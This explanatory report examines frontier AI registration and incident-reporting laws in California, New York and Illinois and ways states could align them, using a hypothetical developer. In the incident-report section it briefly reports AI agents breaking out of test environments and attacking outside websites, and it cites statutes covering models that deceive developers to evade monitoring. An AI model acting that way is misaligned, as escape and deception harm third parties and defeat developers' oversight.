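# Multistate registration and reporting for frontier AI developers

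## What states now require of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Much of the binding American law aimed at them so far comes from California, New York and Illinois. All three states require these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious accidents to a state agency. New York and Illinois also require the largest developers to register and to pay for their own oversight. With multistate registration and reporting, states could administer these requirements jointly, so that a company files once for all of them, or at least files the same thing in each. States already work this way in some older fields, including interstate trucking and insurance.

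Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has its head office in Texas and is owned by a handful of private investors. It took in $2 billion last year, and its newest model, which people use in California, New York and Illinois, needed 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train. For 2027, Larkfield has to file a disclosure statement with New York's financial regulator and a nearly identical one with Illinois's emergency management agency. It must also pay a share of each agency's running costs. Every three months, it sends all three states a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models in-house. If one of its models causes a grave accident, it must notify New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days.

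No interstate compact, common form or other agreement between states on frontier AI filings has come to light as of late November 2026. The nearest thing is political coordination among governors. In October Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who chairs the National Governors Association, began forming a bipartisan group of governors to develop an AI framework, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. On 22 November the association sent Congress a set of recommendations. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes their core as a division of labour in which the federal government would oversee risks of national and international scope, and states would keep room to govern how people use AI in areas that states already oversee. These are shared principles and do not change what Larkfield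 has to file.

### Who the laws reach

All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a processor performs. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are additional training of an existing model. A company can therefore exceed the threshold by continuing to train a model that started below it.

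A frontier developer is a person or company that trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, including registration, which here means filing the company's identity, ownership and contacts with a regulator as a condition of operating. The regulator does not approve any model by accepting the filing.

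Few companies meet these tests. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today and cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of developers will probably grow more slowly, since one company may own several of those models. The revenue test further limits who faces the heavier duties, because it exempts a laboratory that spends heavily on training but sells little. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk and placing extra duties on its developer.

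A California state report from November 2026 seems to address that last gap. Judging by the auditing nonprofit AVERI's endorsement in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), the report recommends that companies investing heavily in AI research count as large frontier developers regardless of revenue.

The requirements can have a wide reach even with few filers. Lawmakers estimate that the three states hold roughly 40% of the US AI market with about 20% of the population, as WTOP News reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Larkfield could not easily give up that market, and its Texas address does not exempt it, because the New York and Illinois registration duties apply to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state.

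The three laws are similar because legislators copied from one another. California's Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed SB 53, a transparency law, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a different bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that this version covered developers who spent over $100 million on computing and set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths, compared with 50 in California.

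Governor Kathy Hochul approved the New York bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk explained. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that some of its provisions still differ markedly from California's. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. OpenAI endorsed that bill and Anthropic supported it, although both companies would have to file under it.

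### What a developer must publish

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must write, publish on its website and follow. In New York and Illinois, the framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that apply past those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and the risks of the company's internal use of its models. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law.

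Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the framework and transparency-report duties in New York and California as identical. The New York and Illinois laws differ at least in wording. New York's requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while Illinois's requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. A New York regulator could use that difference to demand more than an Illinois regulator, though neither law is in force yet and nobody has tried.

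These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

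Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way for the public to contact the developer. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly release with a model, meets the requirement if it contains all of this information. Only Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

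Illinois sets no later start date for transparency reports, so the requirement begins when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its frontier AI framework, but the duty to have a framework begins only on 1 January 2028. Larkfield will have a framework in 2027 anyway, because California and New York require one, and it will presumably use that for its Illinois reports.

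### What a developer must send to the state

Large frontier developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, because companies use their most capable models in-house first and some risks never appear in a public release. In all three states, the summaries are due every three months by default. A developer may propose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. Guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services, as reported in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, makes the summaries due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter.

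The incident report is the duty with a clock on it. The New York and Illinois statutes define a critical safety incident in the same words, and it can take four forms:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury;
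- the model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The threshold for a reportable incident is high. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside websites and companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes California's law as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and reports that advocates of tighter rules want a lower threshold for this reason. Under the New York and Illinois texts, an escape that hurts nobody could still qualify as deception of the developer. The company would have to conclude that its model had used deceptive techniques and that the episode showed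 materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes the initial judgement on both points, and the criteria leave it a lot of discretion.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main civil penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that doesn't report an incident therefore breaks the law without risking those penalties.

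Illinois differs from the other states on audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois agency and the Attorney General. The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so a company could pass its audit despite having failed to report an incident.

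TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected during the debate that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. The objection has some weight because there is little settled practice on what an adequate framework looks like. In response, the act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" and technical expertise, but these requirements define who may audit more clearly than what counts as passing.

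California and New York have no such mandate yet. California has begun to build a supply of verifiers and auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

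The table compares the three laws. Its New York and Illinois columns are based on the statutes, and its California reporting deadlines are based on Davis Wright Tremaine's account.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving agency | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports go to the Attorney General as well |
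| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours, to a suitable public authority | 24 hours, to a suitable public authority |
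| Internal-use risk summary | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | Every three months by default |
| Registration | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
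| Penalty for failing to register | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

Larkfield has $2 billion in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be 0.05 percent of a year's sales. The company is more likely to be deterred by the publicity or by the prospect of repeated $3 million fines for later violations.

### Registering in New York

New York's registration duty is in section 1428 of its General Business Law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Under that section, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, in whole or in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs.

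The statement lists the company's name and every other name under which it does business, its principal place of business, and each of its offices in New York. It also lists three contacts, the first of whom answers inquiries from the regulator and other government bodies. A private or closely held developer must also disclose everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or who did in the preceding five years. A publicly traded developer must disclose only holders of 50% or more. Larkfield, which has few investors, would therefore have to name nearly all of them, while a publicly traded rival whose largest shareholder owns 12% would not have to name any.

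The company renews the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or anything material in the statement changes. For a private AI company, material changes will probably matter more than the two-year deadline, because these companies raise money often and a funding round that brings in a new 5% owner changes the ownership list.

The regulator publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It charges large developers pro rata shares of the cost of administering the act, though the section does not specify what the shares are based on. The sums are not large by the industry's standards. New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the law through computer systems and a team to oversee compliance, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*.

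A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The regulator can also levy any unpaid assessment. A year of daily penalties totals $365,000, less than a thousandth of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large", and on its own would do little to deter a company of this size. But the penalty is added to any other liability under the act, and operating without filing is itself unlawful. It is unclear how strictly the state would enforce that prohibition. The Paypers reported that New York may bring enforcement action against companies that do not register, and that a spokesperson declined to explain how this would work.

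The regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, whom Hochul appointed in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT receives the incident reports and quarterly summaries, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report with aggregated incident data and suggestions for changing the law. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' frameworks. The state's Attorney General, who brings the larger penalty cases, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

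Hochul announced on 21 September that registration would begin in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The state has since opened its online portal. To register, a developer sets up access, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits the statement. The department directs large developers to finish by 1 January 2027, when the duty takes legal effect.

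Illinois has the same deadline, but it has received less attention because much of the commentary on SB 315 focuses on the audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes the bill's disclosure statement, a provision that matches New York's with small changes. It has the same ownership thresholds, three contacts, public list, pro rata fee and penalty of $1,000 a day. The Illinois drafters also copied an error, since both penalty clauses refer to a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines.

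### Which duties overlap

Larkfield has little need for a joint system to publish its framework and transparency reports. It posts them on its own website, and one document can satisfy all three states if it is detailed enough for New York and machine-readable for Illinois.

The filings are separate because each goes to a different government office. New York and Illinois require the same facts in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short plain description. Suppose Larkfield's engineers learn at nine o'clock on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model has escaped its controls and that someone has been hurt. Larkfield's reports to New York and Illinois are due by nine on Thursday 4 March, and its report to California is due on 16 March. Larkfield can meet every deadline by filing all three reports by nine on Thursday, so the mismatch adds little burden. The mismatch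 is a greater disadvantage to California, which has the most AI developers, because a company that uses all the time allowed will inform it twelve days later than the other two states. The quarterly summaries overlap even more than the incident reports, because they cover the same subject and have the same default interval.

New York and Illinois both require registration, while California does not. One form could serve both states almost unchanged, though the obvious obstacle is the renewal period, since a developer that renews every two years would have to renew every year instead. The fees do not overlap in the same way, because each pays for a different agency's work. The Illinois audit report currently has no counterpart elsewhere. The California and Illinois laws also include sections on whistleblower protection, which New York's article lacks, but those duties apply inside the company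 and require no filing.

Neither New York nor Illinois accepts a filing made in another state in place of its own. Both laws let the regulator accept certain federal rules as a substitute, but both impose their duties in addition to those under any other law. Larkfield's report to California therefore does not meet any of its duties in New York, even if the two reports would be word-for-word the same.

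The overlap could also shrink within months. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations California released on 18 November for state-set safety standards, independent verification through training and deployment, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act on these proposals with the legislature from January. Verification would bring California's requirements closer to Illinois's, but a broader definition of an incident would make them differ more from those of both Illinois and New York. Larkfield would then have to report events to California that the other two states do not require it to report.

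## Ways for states to align their rules

A state can impose uniform rules on its own cities and counties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for instance, overrides local rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California has no such power over New York or Illinois. If it widens its definition of a reportable incident, the other two states can copy the change, ignore it or make a different one.

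States that want matching rules have five main instruments, which the table lists from loosest to tightest.

| Instrument | Who must act | Whom it binds | How it changes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied statute | Each legislature, alone | Companies, under each state's own law | Each legislature amends its own version | The versions drift apart |
| Model law | A drafting body, then each legislature | Companies, under each state's own law | The drafters revise the text and every legislature decides again | Legislatures enact it with local changes, or not at all |
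| Mutual recognition | The legislature of each accepting state, usually with an agency to judge equivalence | The accepting state, for as long as it keeps the rule | The accepting state narrows or withdraws it | One state accepts and the other does not, or companies choose the laxest state |
| Agency agreement | Regulators | The agencies that sign, often loosely | The agencies renegotiate, or one leaves | No agency can waive what its own statute demands |
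| Interstate compact | Every member's legislature, in substantially the same words | The member states, as a contract | The members enact the change, or a commission makes rules within its powers | Too few states join, or the text goes out of date |

### Copied statutes

New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act is the clearest case of one state copying another's rules. According to the New York State Senate text, the amendment repeals the version passed in 2025 and replaces it with a new article. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and foundation model come from California's SB 53, as do most of the legislative findings. In one finding, California declares its intent to create more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking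 due care, and New York's version replaces "but" with "and".

Legislative findings impose no duties, but courts consult them when a statute is unclear. Shared findings therefore make New York and California judges slightly more likely to interpret the shared definitions the same way. But neither state's courts have to follow the other's, so they could still interpret identical wording differently.

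New York weakened its bill considerably to match California's. The earlier version would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, and it required broader incident reporting. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the original lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Singer suspect that politics also played a part, because California's text looked less likely to provoke the industry.

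Besides registration and the shorter reporting deadline, New York added an exemption for accredited universities engaged in academic research and gave its regulator, DIGIT, broad power to make rules. The rulemaking power matters more for aligning the two states' rules, because DIGIT can create new reporting or publication duties by regulation, while SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power. New York's requirements could therefore diverge from California's without another vote in the legislature.

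Illinois modeled its registration section on New York's and its whistleblower rules closely on California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the whistleblower rules as going beyond California's because they require an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires all three, and the new requirement in Illinois is the audit.

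Illinois also changed the definition of deployment. Under California's SB 53, giving an outside party access to a model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Illinois added research to those purposes. If Larkfield gives a university laboratory access to an unreleased model for research, Larkfield might have to publish a transparency report in California but not in Illinois.

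Copying another state's rules is attractive because it is fast. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first floor amendment to the Illinois bill on 11 May 2026, and both houses had passed the bill by 29 May, with no House member voting against it on third reading (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, described the law as part of a state-driven push for a national framework.

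Lawyers and analysts disagree about how well states are aligning their rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing before Illinois acted, saw "overwhelming convergence". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The rules have largely converged on what developers publish but differ on what they file.

States have mostly copied each other's milder provisions. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills and finds that the strictest failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. The bills differ most openly on independent audits. California's legislators added a third-party audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York's legislators also dropped one. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would require outside review, while a Massachusetts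 bill, S. 2630, would make it optional but require developers to disclose whether they used it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicted that safety advocates would try to add audits to the California and New York laws. A fourth state that wants to copy existing rules now has to choose whether to include audits.

The existing laws will also need revision, which is where copied statutes are weakest. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly. Many older thresholds would have missed reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to additional training after the initial run. The three state laws count the computing used in that additional training, which meets part of his objection. His other point still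 applies, because a threshold that marks the frontier today will cover many ordinary models in a few years.

Each state has its own timetable for reviewing its rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. New York's regulator first reports on possible changes in 2028, and the Illinois agency in 2029. SB 53 directs the California department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. It does not mention the laws of other states, although their officials could comment as "governmental entities". Adding a sentence that requires the department to consult New York and Illinois would be a simple improvement.

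### Model laws

A model law is a single text that a body outside the state legislatures drafts before any of them acts, then explains and offers to all of them. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, specializes in this work. Its Uniform Commercial Code, written with the American Law Institute, is the basis of commercial law across the country.

States can adopt a respected text quickly, but their rules may later diverge. Ball gives the example of strict liability for defective products, under which a manufacturer pays for harm however careful it was. The American Law Institute set out the rule in its second *Restatement of Torts* in the 1960s, and most states recognised it within a few years. A *Restatement* is written for judges rather than legislators, but the later history is relevant to both. After an insurance-market crisis in the 1980s, states began to cap damages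 and change their standards of negligence and scientific evidence, each in its own way.

No official drafting body appears to have published a model law for frontier developers. SB 53 has served as a substitute, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The closest thing to a text written as a model is Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which the company offered to legislators at the state, federal or international level while the main state bills were under debate. CSIS places it among the lightest of the approaches it compared and was surprised that it lacked measures to protect model weights. A company has an interest in the wording of a law it will have to obey, which is a reason to want a more neutral drafter.

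State lawmakers do have a forum that could commission one. The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which Connecticut Senator James Maroney helped to lead, brought together legislators from most states to share information and bill language. Its best-known work concerned AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and it has no publicly known bill on frontier developers. Legislators who agreed on language in the group still had to get it past their own chambers and governors. In 2024, Colorado enacted a law similar to what the group had discussed, while a related bill in Connecticut stalled. Virginia's governor vetoed another in 2025.

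### Accepting a federal standard

All three frontier AI laws already contain a recognition clause, but it applies to federal standards. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* sets out the common procedure:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
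2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. Meeting that standard then counts as meeting the state duty, and failing to meet it violates state law.

The firm suggests these clauses may also make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly displaces the state laws.

California's emergency office may designate a federal standard but does not have to. The standard must cover incident reporting and aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports directly from companies that choose this route. New York addressed this problem by requiring developers that use its clause to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

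Phillips-Robins and Singer describe New York's clause as a way to meet the state's transparency requirements generally. Morrison Foerster reads both the New York and California clauses as limited to incident reporting. Under California's statute, a developer that follows the federal standard is in compliance only with "this section", the one on incidents, so the narrower reading is correct there. It is probably right for New York too, given where the text of that state's clause came from.

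The Illinois clause is broader but harder to use. A developer that meets a designated federal standard complies with "this Act", rather than with one section of it. But the federal standard must also manage catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The Illinois agency must designate "one or more" federal documents, but none currently appears to meet these conditions. CSIS notes that the executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release.

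It is also unclear whether this clause would excuse a company from registering in Illinois. "This Act" includes the registration section, which suggests that it would. But a company gets credit only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. The registration section also allows only its own exceptions, so Larkfield would be wise to keep filing.

### Accepting another state's filing

States apply mutual recognition to driving licences, so a driver from Ohio can cross Indiana without passing an Indiana test. None of the three frontier AI laws, including SB 53, accepts another state's filing in this way.

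Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as complying with one of its duties if the developer had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by safety and security requirements under the European Union's AI Act. A state could write a similar clause to recognize California's requirements.

Adapted from the federal clauses, a rule for incident reports might read:

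> A frontier developer meets its duty to report an incident to this state if it reports the incident to a listed state by that state's deadline and sends this state's agency a copy at the same time. The agency may list a state only if that state's law covers at least the same incidents, allows no more time to report them and keeps the reports confidential. The agency must remove a state from the list if its law stops meeting these conditions. A developer that relies on this rule and fails to report to the listed state violates this state's law.

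The accepting state's agency would judge equivalence, as it does for federal standards. That arrangement protects each state, but it can let one state recognize another without being recognized in return. California could list New York, whose 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days. New York could not list California, because a report that arrived on the fifteenth day would be far too late. Illinois could probably list New York, though a careful official would first check whether New York's alternative starting point, the developer's own determination, ever makes the reporting period start later than Illinois's.

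The requirement to review the list also has a legal purpose. Courts in some states object when a legislature adopts another government's future amendments in advance. They are less likely to object if an agency checks each listed law after it changes.

Larkfield would save little labour, because it would still send something to every state. The larger gain is that its lawyers could apply one definition and one deadline. Registration is harder to align, since New York and Illinois each ask for the company's offices in their own state. Either state could accept the other's answers on ownership and contacts, but it would still need a short supplement and its own fee.

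### Private certifiers in several states

States could also recognise the same outside certifier. In Ball's proposal, a government authorises and oversees private bodies that check whether a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Developers opt in and, in return, gain protection from tort claims (civil suits for harm) when a customer misuses their models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, because Ball does not think anyone yet knows which approach is best.

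He argues for the bargain mostly by criticizing the alternatives. He expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly. He argues that relying on courts would leave the first real safety standards to judges and juries with no particular expertise, in whatever order lawsuits arrived. As a side benefit, he thinks an intermediary could let developers share safety information that antitrust law might prevent them from exchanging directly.

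A private body can work in all fifty states far more easily than a state agency can, but giving its certificate legal effect in each state is harder. Tort law is mainly state law, as Ball points out, and it varies considerably. If California shielded certified developers from suits under its own law, someone injured in New York could still sue there under New York law. Each state would have to enact the protection separately and decide which certifiers to trust, so states would again face the problem of mutual recognition.

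The main objection is a race to the bottom. Developers choose and presumably pay their certifier, so certifiers have a reason to be lenient. Ball acknowledges this danger and includes safeguards, but accepting certificates across state lines would make it worse. A developer could look for the most lenient certifier in the state with the most lenient supervisor, then use the certificate everywhere. Illinois's audit rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest by banning financial interests and payment by results, but the developer still picks the auditor. Each state that accepts a common certificate would at least need the power to inspect the certifier's work and to reject it without other states' agreement.

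### Agreements between agencies

Regulators can sometimes divide up work without new legislation. State financial regulators do this for money services businesses, which transmit money, cash cheques or exchange currency outside the banking system. A money transmitter that operates nationally needs a licence from almost every state and has to submit much of the same information in each application.

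Seven states, including Illinois, announced what became the Multistate MSB Licensing Agreement in 2018, and many others have since joined. One state reviews the common part of an application, which covers the business plan, the backgrounds of the people in control, cybersecurity, and compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main federal law against money laundering. The other participating states accept that review. Each then checks any additional requirements in its own law and grants or refuses its own licence.

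New York and Illinois could divide their disclosure statements in the same way. One agency would check Larkfield's identity, owners and contacts, and both would use the result. The gain would be smaller than in money transmission because there is less to review: registering a frontier developer involves no decision on whether the company is fit to operate.

States would gain more from sharing the work of analysing developers' reports, since having three small teams read nearly identical summaries is a poor use of scarce experts. Phillips-Robins and Singer observe that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials a method for analysing incident reports or summaries of internal use, and they question whether the states have the capacity to analyse them well.

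Confidentiality law limits what the agencies can share with each other. New York's regulator may pass incident reports to other governmental entities at its discretion. The California and Illinois laws name the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients, but do not mention regulators in other states. Both also restrict summaries of internal use to personnel with a specific need to know. Until those legislatures pass short amendments to allow this sharing, it is safer for the agencies to compare methods and let the developer send each state its own copy.

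### Interstate compacts

An agreement between state agencies cannot waive a filing required by statute, redirect a fee or stop a later legislature from changing the law. To do those things, legislatures have to bind their states to one another through an interstate compact, which leaves each state less flexibility. New York replaced its whole frontier AI article within months of the governor's approval, and a compact member could not have done that alone to a shared text. If California's yearly reviews lead to frequent changes in what counts as a frontier model, a compact that set the threshold at 10^26 operations in its own text would soon be outdated. Its drafters would do better to fix the filing procedure in the compact and put the threshold somewhere easier to amend.

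## How an interstate compact takes effect and binds its members

*A Prophylactic Approach to Compact Constitutionality* (Crocker, 2023) counts more than two hundred existing formal compacts, on subjects from state boundaries to criminal-law enforcement. The closest precedent for frontier AI is the insurance product compact, because it regulates companies through a joint commission that receives filings and makes rules. An insurer can submit a life insurance policy to the commission once and, if the commission approves it, sell the policy in every member state where the insurer is licensed.

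The Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement is looser. Its members have agreed to simplify their sales taxes in the same way, but each does so through its own law.

### From draft to first meeting

State insurance commissioners drafted the insurance compact through their national association, which finished the text in July 2003, according to Ballotpedia's *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact*. They left basic terms such as "life insurance" and "annuity" undefined. According to a drafting note in the Insurance Compact's *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact*, the commission should define these terms by rule because insurance products keep changing and the members would find the compact difficult to amend. The same reasoning applies to the definition of a frontier model, but letting a commission write that definition raises a constitutional problem, which the insurance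 commission later encountered in Colorado.

Each legislature then enacts the text as a statute. A compact is a contract, so its members must accept the same terms, and a legislature that rewrites an article is in effect making a counter-offer. The insurance compact's drafters supplied a separate preamble for local matters, such as who represents the state. Illinois used it when it joined, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact* names the state's Director of Insurance as its representative before adopting the shared text.

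The compact allows one substantial difference between members. A state may refuse all standards for long-term care insurance when it joins, and the other members have agreed not to treat that refusal as a change to the terms. An AI compact that included Illinois's annual audit could likewise let California and New York refuse the audit and still join.

The insurance compact came into force in two stages. It became binding once two states, Colorado and Utah, had enacted it, but the commission could not set standards or approve products until 26 states had joined or the members accounted for more than 40% of national premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The 26th state joined in May 2006 and Minnesota soon became the 27th, which brought the members' share of premiums to 41%. The commission then held its first meeting as a working regulator on 13 June, as Insurance Journal's *States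 promise quicker insurance product, filing approval under new system* (2006) reported. This was nearly three years after the drafters finished the text. The members' first tasks under the compact were to adopt bylaws by majority vote and elect officers.

To take effect, the *Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement* (2016) needed at least ten member states that together had at least 20% of the population of all states with a sales tax. A state counted only after it brought its own tax law into line, but the drafters softened this condition by admitting "associate" members, whose laws complied with the agreement as a whole but not with every provision. Accounting Today's *E-Commerce SSUTA to Begin in October* reported that seventeen states with 25.3% of the relevant population qualified as full or associate members. The agreement took effect on 1 October 2005, as Johnson told the Senate Finance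 Committee.

### A trigger for three founding states

California, New York and Illinois would be the natural founders of an AI compact. None of them was among the 27 original members of the insurance commission, and none is a full member of the sales tax agreement today, judging from the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Public Notice* (2025). Both arrangements could start without the biggest states because many smaller states dealt with the same insurers and retailers. Almost no states besides these three have adopted frontier AI laws. The table applies the older arrangements' triggers for taking effect to the three states.

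| Entry rule | California, New York and Illinois together |
|---|---|
| Two states (insurance, first stage) | Met, with one state to spare |
| 26 states (insurance, second stage) | 23 states short |
| More than 40% of activity (insurance, alternative second stage) | Too close to call |
| Ten states with 20% of the population (sales tax) | About 22% of the US population in the 2020 census, but seven states short |

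If an AI compact required many states to join before it took effect, it would be delayed for years. Connecticut's SB 5 also regulates frontier developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But even if Michigan and Massachusetts passed their bills, only six states would have such laws.

States without an AI law could join, since a compact can create the duties itself. A small state might want to receive incident reports without setting up an agency to collect them. But its legislature would spend time on companies that mostly operate elsewhere, and it could get much of the benefit by reading what the larger states publish. A compact on surplus lines insurance (cover from insurers a state has not licensed) never took effect because too few states joined.

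A share-of-activity test looks better for the three founding states, but the activity would be hard to measure. Lawmakers put the states' combined market share at roughly 40%, which might not meet the insurance compact's threshold of more than 40%. The insurance compact's drafters could use premium records that the commissioners' association already kept, but no comparable records exist for frontier AI. The result would depend on whether the states counted revenue from local users, data centres or head offices. California alone might pass a test based on head offices.

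A compact's trigger should depend on what the compact needs to work. The National Popular Vote compact, under which members would award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, needs states that together hold a majority of electoral votes, because with fewer they could not guarantee that candidate's victory. A common filing system has no such minimum. New York and Illinois could open one by themselves, and Larkfield would immediately have one fewer registration form to complete.

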